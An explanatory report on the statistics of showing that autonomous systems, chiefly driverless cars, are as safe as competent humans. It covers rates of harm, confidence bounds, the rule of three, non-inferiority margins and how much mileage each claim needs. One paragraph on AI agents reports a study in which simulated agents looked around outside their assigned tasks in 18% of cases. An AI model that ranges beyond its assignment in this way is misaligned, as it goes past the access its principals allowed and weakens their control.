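# How to show statistically that an autonomous system is as safe as a competent human

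## What does it mean to say that a machine is as safe as a competent human?

An autonomous system is a machine that does a job without a person directing each step. Some drive cars, some read medical images, and some of the newest operate other software on a user's behalf. Regulators, insurers and the public often ask whether such a system is as safe as a competent human doing the same work. Competent people cause accidents too, so a single crash or missed tumour is little evidence that the system is less safe than they are. The comparison has to be statistical, based on how often each causes harm over a large amount of work.

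The comparison is of aggregate risk, which is the expected harm per unit of activity, summed over every kind of situation and everyone affected, including bystanders. A system can have a lower aggregate risk than people and still do worse than them in particular situations. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, says this is possible for driverless cars. The cars are never drunk or tired, but they might handle bad weather worse than a person would, and they make crashes caused by cyberattacks possible. In aggregate risk, harm avoided in one situation offsets harm added in another. Whether it should is an ethical question that statistics can't settle, since the person killed by a machine's odd mistake is usually not the person a drunk driver would have killed.

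### Harm divided by exposure

The everyday claim can be put into numbers by using a rate of harm, which is harm divided by exposure, meaning the miles driven, hours flown or patients seen while the harm was counted. In the United States in 2013, motor vehicle crashes killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, which Kalra and Paddock express as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate of reported injuries was 77 per 100 million miles. Either rate can serve as a human benchmark, the rate of harm for the human group the machine is compared with.

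The rate ratio is the system's rate, calculated the same way, divided by the benchmark. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and 0.5 means half the harm per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison by Kusano and colleagues that covered 7.1 million miles driven by the taxi company Waymo's cars with nobody in the driver's seat. The rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark (a rate ratio of 0.2), and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below (a ratio of 0.45). These ratios differ even though they describe the same cars over the same miles, so a rate ratio is hard to interpret without knowing which harm was counted.

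People often leave out the exposure. US rules require certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes that involve automated driving, but the number of reports is a poor basis for ranking companies by safety, because a company that drives ten times as far has roughly ten times the opportunity to crash. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such counts are not estimates of risk until somebody defines the exposure behind them.

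The conditions matter as well as the distance. A system's operational design domain is the places, roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. In an invented example, human drivers injure one person per million miles on dry roads and nine per million miles on ice, and do a tenth of their driving on ice, so their overall rate is 1.8 per million miles. A driverless car that drives only on dry roads injures 1.5 people per million miles. Its rate is 17% below the overall human rate but 50% above the human rate on dry roads. Lin and colleagues treat the domain as part of the safety claim, so evidence from dry roads supports a claim about dry roads, and a wider claim needs more evidence.

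### What chance does to a small count

Accidents happen irregularly, so the measured rate will differ from the true one. This variation is usually described with the Poisson model, which assumes that every mile carries the same tiny chance of an accident and that one accident doesn't change the chance of another. Under those assumptions, the expected count alone determines the probability of any given number of accidents. The typical scatter is the square root of the expected count, so an expected 4 accidents will commonly turn out as anything from 2 to 6, and an expected 400 as anything from 380 to 420, a much smaller range in proportion.

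Suppose an autonomous fleet has driven 2 million miles and injured 2 people in a region where human drivers injure 2 people per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would injure 4 people on average over that distance, but it would still have a 24% chance of injuring 2 or fewer. The fleet's rate ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't establish its operator's claim that the cars are twice as safe as people.

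A confidence interval shows how far an estimate may plausibly be off by chance. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in at least 95% of repetitions of the study. For this fleet, the interval for the rate ratio runs from about 0.06 to 1.8. Often only the upper end matters, because the concern is that the cars are more dangerous than they look. The upper confidence bound is the highest rate of harm compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. At 95%, it is about 1.6 times the human rate, which is lower than 1.8 because the whole 5% allowance for error is now on one side. Two injuries in 2 million miles could therefore come from a fleet far safer than human drivers or from one 1.5 times as dangerous.

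A decision based on such data can be wrong in two ways. A type I error is approving a system that is no better than the benchmark, and a type II error is rejecting one that is better. Kalra and Paddock call mistaken approval "a dangerous proposition". They think mistaken rejection may trouble people less, but they consider it serious too, because it holds back a useful technology while human drivers continue to crash. By convention, researchers usually cap the chance of a type I error at 5%. A study's power is the probability that it will confirm a true safety claim and so avoid a type II error.

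A safety test can have very low power, meaning that it will probably miss a real improvement. In the invented example, 4 injuries would be expected over 2 million miles at the human rate, and a test at the 5% level accepts that the fleet is better only if there are no injuries. Even one is too many, because a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have one injury or none 9% of the time. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers has a 14% chance of having no injuries over that distance, so the test would probably miss the improvement. Over 20 million miles, the same fleet would pass about 98% of the time.

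For years, this mistake made doctors slow to recognize the value of clot-dissolving treatment after a heart attack. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes 24 trials of the treatment, only five of which found a statistically significant benefit. When researchers pooled the trials, they found that the treatment cut deaths by 22%.

The arithmetic so far treats the human benchmark as exactly known. Kalra and Paddock point out that one year's figures are only an estimate, that many crashes go unreported, and that human driving changes over time (the US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994). Allowing for this uncertainty widens the interval. The Poisson model also assumes that accidents are independent, which may not be true when many copies of one program are running. A common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many copies fail together,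 would cause a cluster of accidents after a long clean record.

### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose the fleet has now driven 20 million miles and injured 36 people, and that human drivers would injure 40 over the same distance. The rate ratio is 0.9, and its 95% upper bound is about 1.19. One might say four different things about this record.

| Claim | Condition | 36 injuries against an expected 40 |
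|---|---|---|
| No difference was found | The test for a difference is not significant | True, but weak |
| The system is better | Upper bound on the rate ratio is below 1 | Not established |
| The system is not worse by more than a margin | Upper bound on the rate ratio is below 1 plus the margin | Established for a margin of 20%, not for 10% |
| The system meets an absolute limit | Upper bound on the rate itself is below the limit | Established for 3 injuries per million miles, not for 2 |

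A superiority test checks whether the system is better than the benchmark, while a non-inferiority test checks whether it is no more than a set margin worse. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains why the weaker result can be useful. If two treatments have roughly the same effect, a superiority test will usually fail, and a sceptic can always blame the failure on too small a study. In a non-inferiority test, researchers instead set the margin in advance as the largest disadvantage they would accept, then try to rule out anything bigger.

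Nobody can prove that a machine is exactly as safe as a competent human. According to *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, supporting a claim of exact equality would take an estimate with no bias and infinite precision, which no amount of data can supply. An advocate has to claim either that the machine is safer or that it is not worse by more than the non-inferiority margin, the largest excess of harm that will still count as "as safe". The size of the margin is a judgement about acceptable harm, and it can produce odd results. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) shows that a large enough study can find a real difference that also falls within the range the researchers called negligible. A fleet that injures 4,200 people where human drivers would injure 4,000 is detectably worse than they are, but it still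 passes a non-inferiority test with a 10% margin.

Testing against an absolute limit requires no human comparison group, although people often derive the limit from human records. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) uses an illustrative limit of one severe outcome per 10 million tests, based on a UK rate of about 1.7 fatal crashes per 10 million hours of driving. In the paper, the tester can either presume that the car breaches the limit and require data that show otherwise, or presume that it meets the limit and fail it only on evidence that it doesn't. A car with one severe outcome in a million tests has an observed rate ten times the limit, but it passes under the second presumption because a car exactly at the limit would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one such outcome in that many tests.

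The remaining claim, "no difference was found", deserves distrust because the easiest way to reach it is to collect very little data. If the invented trial covered only 100,000 miles, we would expect human drivers to injure 0.2 people over that distance. If the fleet injured nobody, no test would find a significant difference, but a fleet five times as dangerous as the drivers would also have a 37% chance of injuring nobody. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule. After no events in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit on the risk is 3/*n*. Here that limit is three injuries per 100,000 miles, or 30 per million, which is fifteen times the human rate in the example.

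Real records can contain just as little evidence. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death, nearly always with a trained operator ready to take over. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused 0.014 deaths on average over that distance. Under Eypasch and colleagues' rule, the cars' record is consistent with a death rate some 200 times the human one. Nobody believes the cars were that dangerous, but the evidence against it has to come from something other than the absence of deaths.

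*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that removing participants from a trial makes a non-significant result more likely without making the two groups any more alike. Researchers nonetheless treat non-significant results as evidence of equivalence. Altman and Bland cite a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Greene and colleagues reviewed 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence, and in 59 of them the claim was based on a non-significant superiority test.

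### Driving, medicine and AI agents

The difficulty of the comparison depends on the work. In driving, serious harm is rare and exposure is easy to measure because cars record their mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless distance at 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. That provides enough data on minor crashes but little on deaths, since human drivers would cause about two deaths over 200 million miles at the 2013 national rate. Outsiders also depend on operators for mileage figures, which only some operators publish, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes.

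Medical decisions are numerous, and each one can be graded. A system and a group of doctors can read the same scans, and later tests or an expert panel can establish who was right. When there are several errors per hundred cases, researchers can learn a good deal from a few thousand patients. The weak point is the grading, because wrong readings range from those that do no harm because a colleague catches them an hour later to those that may kill the patient.

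Both basic inputs are missing for general-purpose AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly disclosed events. A generative system itself acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) did real harm. That share depends on which events people disclose, and nobody knows how many agent runs produced them. It is therefore wrong to read it as a 24% risk, as the paper itself warns.

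Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, propose counting completed tasks as the missing measure of exposure. They followed 200 agents through 18 tasks each in a simulated workplace, and agents looked around outside their assignments in 18% of the 3,600 tasks. This rate has a known denominator but no human benchmark, because no people did the tasks, and such snooping is at most a warning sign of harm. Tasks are also less uniform than miles, since one may be writing a spreadsheet formula and the next changing a hospital's records.

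### What the claim has to fix in advance

In all three kinds of work, whoever makes the claim has to decide how much data to collect, which humans to compare with and under which conditions, and what standard of proof to apply. They should decide this before seeing the results. The record of 36 injuries passes with a 20% margin but fails with a 10% one, so an operator who chose the margin afterwards could pick the one that passes.

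The answer can depend on who counts as competent. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal US crashes, so a benchmark that includes drunk drivers is easier to beat than one that excludes them. The standard of proof also varies. Most fields use 95% or 99% confidence, but Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components.

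## How much operation must be observed before rare harms can be compared?

The rarer a harm is, the longer a system has to operate before anyone can learn much from its record. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, and much of the later argument starts from their figures. Their easiest case is a car that never has an accident.

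### What a clean record can show

Suppose a car has driven *n* miles without killing anyone, and let *p* be the true chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − *p*. If the miles are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes a clean record unlikely, and the 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which the record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

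(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is tiny, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *pn* is about 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three that Eypasch and colleagues presented to surgeons. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which differs noticeably from 3/*n* only in small samples. After ten cases without the harm, the exact bound is 26% and 3/*n* is 30%, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* reserves the rule for samples above 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that nobody suffered during a trial. The same paper warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is, because 3/*n* is an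 upper bound and the actual risk may lie anywhere below it.

The rule also gives the distance needed for a chosen benchmark, *n* = 3/*p*. Kalra and Paddock used the US rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. These rates give distances of 275 million miles for deaths, 3.9 million for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. Human drivers would cause an average of three such events over each distance, and the car has to cause none. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to reach the distance for deaths. Lowering the confidence level to 50% cuts the distance for deaths to 64 million miles, and raising it to 99% increases the distance to about 420 million.

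These distances are minimums because they assume no deaths, and a car safer than human drivers could easily cause one. A car 20% safer would cause an average of 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles and would have a 9% chance of causing none. Even a car 80% safer would have only a 55% chance of causing none. One death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to 578 million.

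The tester has to decide beforehand how many deaths to allow. Suppose a company plans to allow none, but one occurs, so it extends the test to 435 million miles in the hope of having no more. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers then has nearly an 8% chance of passing, at either the original distance or the extended one, instead of the intended 5%.

### Showing that a car is safer

Autonomous cars will sometimes kill people, so a realistic test has to allow for some deaths and still bring the upper bound below the human rate. Kalra and Paddock's method treats the number of deaths, *x*, as a Poisson count, which has a standard deviation of about √*x*. The upper 95% bound on the expected number of deaths is then roughly *x* + 1.645√*x*, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. The cars pass if this bound is lower than *h*, the number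 of deaths that human drivers would cause over the same distance.

Let *r* be the true rate ratio, so that the cars cause *rh* deaths on average. Putting *rh* in place of *x* gives the point at which a typical record just passes:

*rh* + 1.645√(*rh*) = *h*

which rearranges to

*h* = 1.645² × *r* / (1 − *r*)²

For cars 20% safer than human drivers, *r* is 0.8 and *h* is 54 deaths. Human drivers cause that many deaths in about 5 billion miles, and the cars would cause 43 over the same distance.

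At that distance the test has only 50% power, because the cars are about equally likely to cause more or fewer than 43 deaths. Reaching 80% power requires an extra allowance for bad luck, so 1.645 is replaced by 1.645 + 0.842. This raises *h* to 124 deaths and the distance to 11.3 billion miles, which would take the 100-car fleet 518 years.

Kalra and Paddock report the same results, 5 billion miles in their text and 11 billion in their summary table. A press account, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, changes the 5 billion to 500 billion. This must be an error, because the article also says the drive would take 225 years, whereas 100 cars would need nearly 23,000 years to drive 500 billion miles.

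The distance needed depends mostly on (1 − *r*)², the square of the advantage, so halving a small advantage roughly quadruples the mileage. If the cars are only 5% safer than people, Kalra and Paddock's figure rises to 215 billion miles, which they call "almost ludicrous". Even without a comparison to people, estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

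The formula is unreliable when the car is much safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock say that the bell curve is a fair substitute for the Poisson distribution only when the expected count is above 30. For a car 80% safer than people, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is too low, since even a car with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact Poisson test gives 578 million. Human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths over that distance, and the car passes if it causes two or fewer, which a car 80% safer does 87% of the time. At shorter distances, the test allows at most one death, and a car 80% safer never has more than a 75% chance of passing.

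The table uses the exact test throughout, with 95% confidence and at least 80% power. Showing a 20% advantage then takes 12.9 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure is 11.3 billion because their approximate upper bound is slightly too low.

| True advantage over human drivers | Events human drivers would cause | Most events allowed | Miles, deaths | Miles, reported injuries | Miles, reported crashes |
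|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, if no event occurs | 3.0 | 0 | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 4.7 | 1 | 435 million | 6.2 million | 2.5 million |
| 80% | 6.3 | 2 | 578 million | 8.2 million | 3.3 million |
| 50% | 19.4 | 12 | 1.8 billion | 25 million | 10 million |
| 20% | 141 | 121 | 12.9 billion | 183 million | 74 million |
| 10% | 590 | 550 | 54 billion | 770 million | 310 million |

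To show that it is safer than human drivers, a car that is 80% safer needs less than a twentieth of the mileage of one that is 20% safer. A company planning a study has to guess the true advantage, and if it guesses too high, it will plan too few miles and probably get an inconclusive result.

The table treats deaths as separate events, although one crash can kill several people. The United States had 35,091 road deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes in 2015, so counting fatal crashes instead would lengthen the table's distances for deaths by about 9%.

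The table also treats the human rate as exactly known, but the sampling error in that rate matters very little. On its safety web page, Waymo compares 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million driverless miles with 17.8 billion miles of local human driving. It then recalculates the confidence interval as though there were less human data, and finds almost no change as long as the data cover more than 100 million miles. Random variation is typically about 17% for a count of 34 crashes and 0.6% for the roughly 29,000 human crashes, so nearly all the sampling uncertainty comes from the driverless data. More human miles would not correct for unreported crashes, however.

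### Counting crashes instead of deaths

The simplest way to reduce the amount of driving that must be observed is to compare a more common harm. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes rather than deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and that driverless cars will still have them. From RAND's graph, he read that a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each.

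His figure is about right for a car that never crashes. The rule of three gives 1.6 million miles for reported crashes and 0.8 million with an allowance for unreported ones. Kalra and Paddock had also said that a few million miles could be enough to compare crash and injury rates. But Google's test fleet at the time had 11 crashes in its 1.3 million miles, four of them serious enough to require a report to the motor vehicle authorities. Human drivers would have had between 2.5 and 5 crashes over that distance, depending on the allowance for unreported ones, so the record couldn't show that the cars were as safe.

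Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied to Bishop that the million miles would count only if driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human driving. Otherwise a company could build up its miles on interstate highways, which carry about a quarter of US mileage but account for only about 12% of fatal crashes.

A car that is much better than people at avoiding injuries is probably better at avoiding deaths too, so injury records provide some evidence about deaths. Human drivers cause one death for every 71 reported injuries. A fleet that causes 80% fewer injuries than human drivers would match their death rate only if it caused five times as many deaths per injury, which would be surprising in ordinary cars at ordinary speeds. But if the fleet causes only 20% fewer injuries, 1.25 times as many deaths per injury is enough. That could happen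 if the cars were better than people at preventing low-speed collisions but no better at preventing high-speed ones. Bishop's proposal therefore works best for cars with a large advantage, though even then it needs an assumption about severity that a count of crashes can't test.

He was right that the distances are manageable for claims about injuries. The table shows that 8.2 million miles are enough to demonstrate an 80% lower injury rate. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow "statistical conclusions about safety and reliability", which is true of deaths and of small advantages. By 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers could split the crashes into eleven types and find significant reductions in several of them (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*).

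### Deploying first and watching

The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles to test a robocar* makes a more radical objection, that nobody should have to prove safety in advance. It compares driverless cars to teenagers, who get a licence after a short test, on the presumption that they will drive like other teenagers, and lose it if their record turns out badly. Under the post's similar proposal for driverless cars, developers would test them on tracks, in simulation and with safety drivers, then release them on trial and withdraw them if incidents were too frequent.

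This approach requires the operator to prove less than even a non-inferiority test would. The cars stay on the road until the evidence shows that they are less safe than competent human drivers, so how well the approach protects people depends on how quickly that evidence would emerge.

Over 20 million miles, human drivers would injure about 15 people, and a fleet twice as dangerous would injure about 31. A regulator who withdraws the cars at 23 injuries will catch the dangerous fleet 94% of the time and wrongly withdraw a fleet as safe as human drivers 4% of the time. Catching the dangerous fleet this way means accepting about 15 additional injuries. A regulator who watches only deaths needs 1.4 billion miles for the same reliability, and about 15 additional people will have died by then. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable safeguard against common harms, but for deaths it moves the long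 wait to after the release, when the public bears the risk.

The comparison with teenagers has a weakness. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that a brief driving test is enough for people because society has long experience of how human abilities develop, but it has no such experience of software. A bad teenage driver is also only one driver, while a fleet is open to common-cause failure, in which one fault affects many vehicles. However, an operator can ground or repair a whole fleet at once.

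Koopman and Wagner still think that cars will have to go on the road before there is enough data to show statistically that they are safe. Their example is an imaginary test programme of 10 billion simulated miles, built from 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. A hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If there are 100 such hazards, about 37 will be missing, and the cars will meet one of the missing hazards every 2.7 million miles on average.

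They propose releasing a car once its *expected* safety is acceptable, even if the error bars still include unacceptable outcomes. In return, the developer must do as much testing as is practicable, follow sound engineering practice, keep a strong safety culture and investigate near misses without waiting for fatal crashes to accumulate. The developer may not justify a low initial standard by arguing that later updates will fix the faults. These conditions are sensible but harder to check than the number of miles driven.

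A regulator can also limit the damage by letting the fleet grow in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, which bases each stage on a cautious prediction from the safe operation so far. The rule of three roughly illustrates this. After 50 million miles without a death, the upper bound is 6 deaths per 100 million miles, so the next 5 million miles should cause no more than 0.3 deaths on average. The bound is still over five times the human rate, but the next stage puts few people at risk.

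RAND's own researchers held a similar view. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that adapt as evidence comes in. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks and called widespread deployment "the true test". RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* summarises a later comparison by Kalra and Groves of 500 scenarios for introducing the cars. The results suggest that earlier introduction could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. But Koopman and Wagner observe that the model behind them assumes the cars' safety is perfectly known on the day of release. The results are therefore a reason not to wait for safer cars, but they don't help a regulator who can't tell how safe the present ones are.

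### When the software changes

All the distances so far assume a constant rate of harm. The rate for driverless cars changes because developers revise the software, often in response to the same crashes counted in the test. A fix for one fault reaches every car, so the rate should fall over time, though a revision can also introduce a new fault.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, takes the strict view that the mileage count must restart after any change to the code. Its target is a car a thousand times safer than a human driver, with one fatal accident per billion hours, and it estimates that verifying this would take 30 billion miles. The usual standard, the rule of three, would require 90 billion miles without a fatal accident, because a car exactly at the target rate would average one fatal accident over 30 billion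 miles and have a 37% chance of none.

Nobody could meet the strict rule even for the ordinary human death rate. Waymo's total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million at the end of June 2026, or nearly 17 million a month. At that pace, Waymo would need more than 16 months without a software change to drive 275 million miles on one version. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles to test a robocar* reasonably replies that each version closely resembles the last, so the earlier miles are still some evidence of the current version's safety.

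Waymo pools the miles from all its releases in most of its analyses, partly because splitting them by release would reduce statistical power. But a pooled rate is an average over the whole period, and the newest version could be better or worse than that. Deciding how much of the older evidence applies to the newest version is a separate problem.

### What the assessor already believes

Kalra and Paddock's calculation also leaves out what an assessor knows before testing begins, such as how the developer designed and checked the car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes this knowledge through Bayesian inference, which starts from a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. The assessor only has to state one belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then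 finds the least favourable complete set of beliefs that fits this statement and updates that set.

In the least favourable case with no deaths so far, the car is in effect either exactly 100 times safer than people or barely worse than they are. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that it is safer has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to be 95% sure, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 2.1. A record of 69 million miles without a death does this, because the safer car would almost certainly have such a record and the worse car would have one only 47% of the time. For an assessor who starts out 10% confident, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. The classical figure of 275 million miles lies between the two.

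The required mileage is lower entirely because of the initial belief. A car no safer than people has nearly an even chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so someone who doubts the 90% has little reason to be persuaded by the record. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and can be verified by conventional engineering methods. A developer and a regulator who disagree about that evidence will also disagree about how many miles are needed.

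High initial confidence in a system's safety can also increase the mileage needed. Zhao and colleagues consider how far a fleet that has caused 43 deaths must drive to show that its death rate is at least 20% below the human rate. If the assessor starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, 6.4 billion miles are enough. Under their cautious method, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 79 billion miles, because so many deaths are hard to reconcile with that belief.

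### From 1.3 million miles to 271 million

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 209 times the distance driven by Google's early test fleet. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a 100-car fleet would need more than seven years to show an injury rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. At its recent pace, Waymo would drive the table's 183 million miles in about 11 months.

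Waymo has driven far enough to pass every threshold in the table for injuries and crashes except those for a 10% advantage. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, and the table shows that an advantage of that size requires only about 8 million miles. The table uses national rates, but Waymo compares itself with human driving in its own cities. Injury crashes are more frequent there, so the required distances are shorter.

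For deaths, the fleet was about 3.5 million miles short of the lowest threshold, 275 million miles, which it would have passed in early July at the same pace. But that threshold applies only to a record without a death. With one death, the fleet would reach the required 435 million miles in the spring of 2027, and with two it would need until early 2028. If its true death rate were only 20% lower than that of human drivers, the required 12.9 billion miles would take more than 60 years without further growth. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it has too few miles for a significant result.

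The most severe outcome Waymo publishes a comparison for is a crash with a serious injury or a death. Its human benchmark is 0.21 such crashes per million miles, so a car that is 80% safer needs about 30 million miles to show the difference, and Waymo has driven nine times that. Most of these crashes injure people but don't kill anyone, though. Human drivers would have had about 57 of them over Waymo's total distance, but at the national rate they would have caused only three deaths.

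## What test and what level of significance should the claim have to pass?

A statistical test starts by assuming the opposite of what the tester hopes to show. The tester rejects this assumption, called the null hypothesis, in favor of the alternative hypothesis only if the data would be surprising were the null hypothesis true. Let *r* be the system's true rate of harm divided by the human benchmark, and let *m* be the non-inferiority margin, so that a 10% margin is 0.1.

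| Test | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis (the claim) |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | *r* ≥ 1 | *r* < 1 |
| Non-inferiority | *r* ≥ 1 + *m* | *r* < 1 + *m* |

In both tests, the system counts as too dangerous until the data show otherwise. The significance level is the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes, where the limit is *r* = 1 or *r* = 1 + *m*, depending on the test. A more dangerous system is less likely to pass.

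The limit can also be well below the human rate. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) set it between a twentieth and a thousandth of the German rate of fatal accidents. They assume that people want machines to fail 10 to 100 times less often than humans do, and they allot only part of the remaining risk to the software that interprets camera images. They admit that these factors are rough assumptions. Showing that a system meets even the most lenient of these limits would require about 15 billion kilometres without a fatal accident.

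A claim of being "as safe as" people needs a margin, meaning a limit set slightly above the human rate. If the margin is zero, the non-inferiority test becomes the superiority test, and a system exactly as safe as people passes only 5% of the time, however far it drives. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes arguments that infer a system's safety from its being "no worse than baseline". Such an argument needs a margin before anyone can usefully test it.

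No test, however long, can prove that a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers. If human drivers would have *h* crashes on average over the test distance, the estimated ratio of an equally safe fleet's crash rate to the human rate has a standard error of about 1/√*h*, which is still 0.1% when *h* is one million.

### How much driving a claim of parity takes

Suppose a fleet really is exactly as safe as human drivers, and its operator wants to show that it is no more than 10% worse. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated ratio scatters around zero with a standard error of about 1/√*h*, and the limit lies at ln(1 + *m*). For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the limit has to be 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors away from zero. This gives

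*h* = (1.645 + 0.842)² / (ln(1 + *m*))²

A 10% margin therefore requires about 680 expected crashes, assuming the human benchmark is known exactly. At Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, that would take 3.2 billion miles, or 16 years at Waymo's recent pace. The table also gives the expected crashes for other margins and stricter significance levels, all at 80% power.

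| Margin | 5% level | 1% level | 0.01% level | Miles at the 5% level, serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 124 | 202 | 418 | 0.6 billion |
| 10% | 680 | 1,105 | 2,290 | 3.2 billion |
| 5% | 2,597 | 4,216 | 8,737 | 12.4 billion |

The amount of driving the test requires depends more on the margin than on the significance level. Halving the margin from 10% to 5% nearly quadruples the driving, while cutting the chance of a wrongful pass from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10,000 multiplies it by only 3.4.

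For a fleet with a clean record, the required distance also grows fairly slowly as the level gets stricter. Gottschalk and colleagues generalize the rule of three to any significance level *α* by replacing the 3 with −ln(*α*), so the distance roughly triples between the same two levels. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) reports an older calculation by Smith at 99% confidence, which required 725,000 miles without a crash, or 300 million without a fatal one. At 95% confidence, the distances would be about 470,000 and 195 million miles.

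A fleet that is safer than people can pass sooner. If it is 20% safer, a non-inferiority test with a 10% margin requires about 70 expected crashes, half the 141 that a superiority test requires. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board as enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in the mildest collisions.

### What the 5% level assumes about costs

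The 5% level is a convention that wasn't derived from the consequences of approving or rejecting a driverless car, but using it implies a judgment about them. Suppose a fleet is equally likely, before the test, to be exactly as safe as people or 10% worse. If 680 crashes are expected at the human rate, the fleet passes the 5% test with up to 702. A count near 702 is nearly three times as likely to come from the safer fleet as from the worse one. That cut-off therefore minimizes expected harm only if approving the worse fleet does nearly three times as much harm as rejecting the better one.

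If the operator doubles the driving, the 5% level is still the best cut-off only if wrongful approval is about 0.6 times as bad as wrongful rejection. Few regulators would accept that weighting. The extra data could be used to make both errors rarer, but if the level stays at 5%, it only increases the test's power.

The harm from a wrong decision also depends on the size of the fleet. If a 100-car trial fleet like Kalra and Paddock's were 10% more deadly than human drivers, it would cause one extra death every 42 years on average, at the 2013 national rate. An equally deadly fleet that did a tenth of all US driving would cause about 330 extra deaths a year.

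Wrongful rejection also does more harm at larger scale. Keeping a national fleet off the road when it is 10% safer than human drivers would lead to about 330 avoidable deaths a year. The deciding factor is therefore how long each mistake would last. Rejecting a small trial can make the mistake permanent, because it prevents the driving that could have provided the evidence to correct it. If a national expansion is rejected, the existing cars can still collect more evidence, although that may take years.

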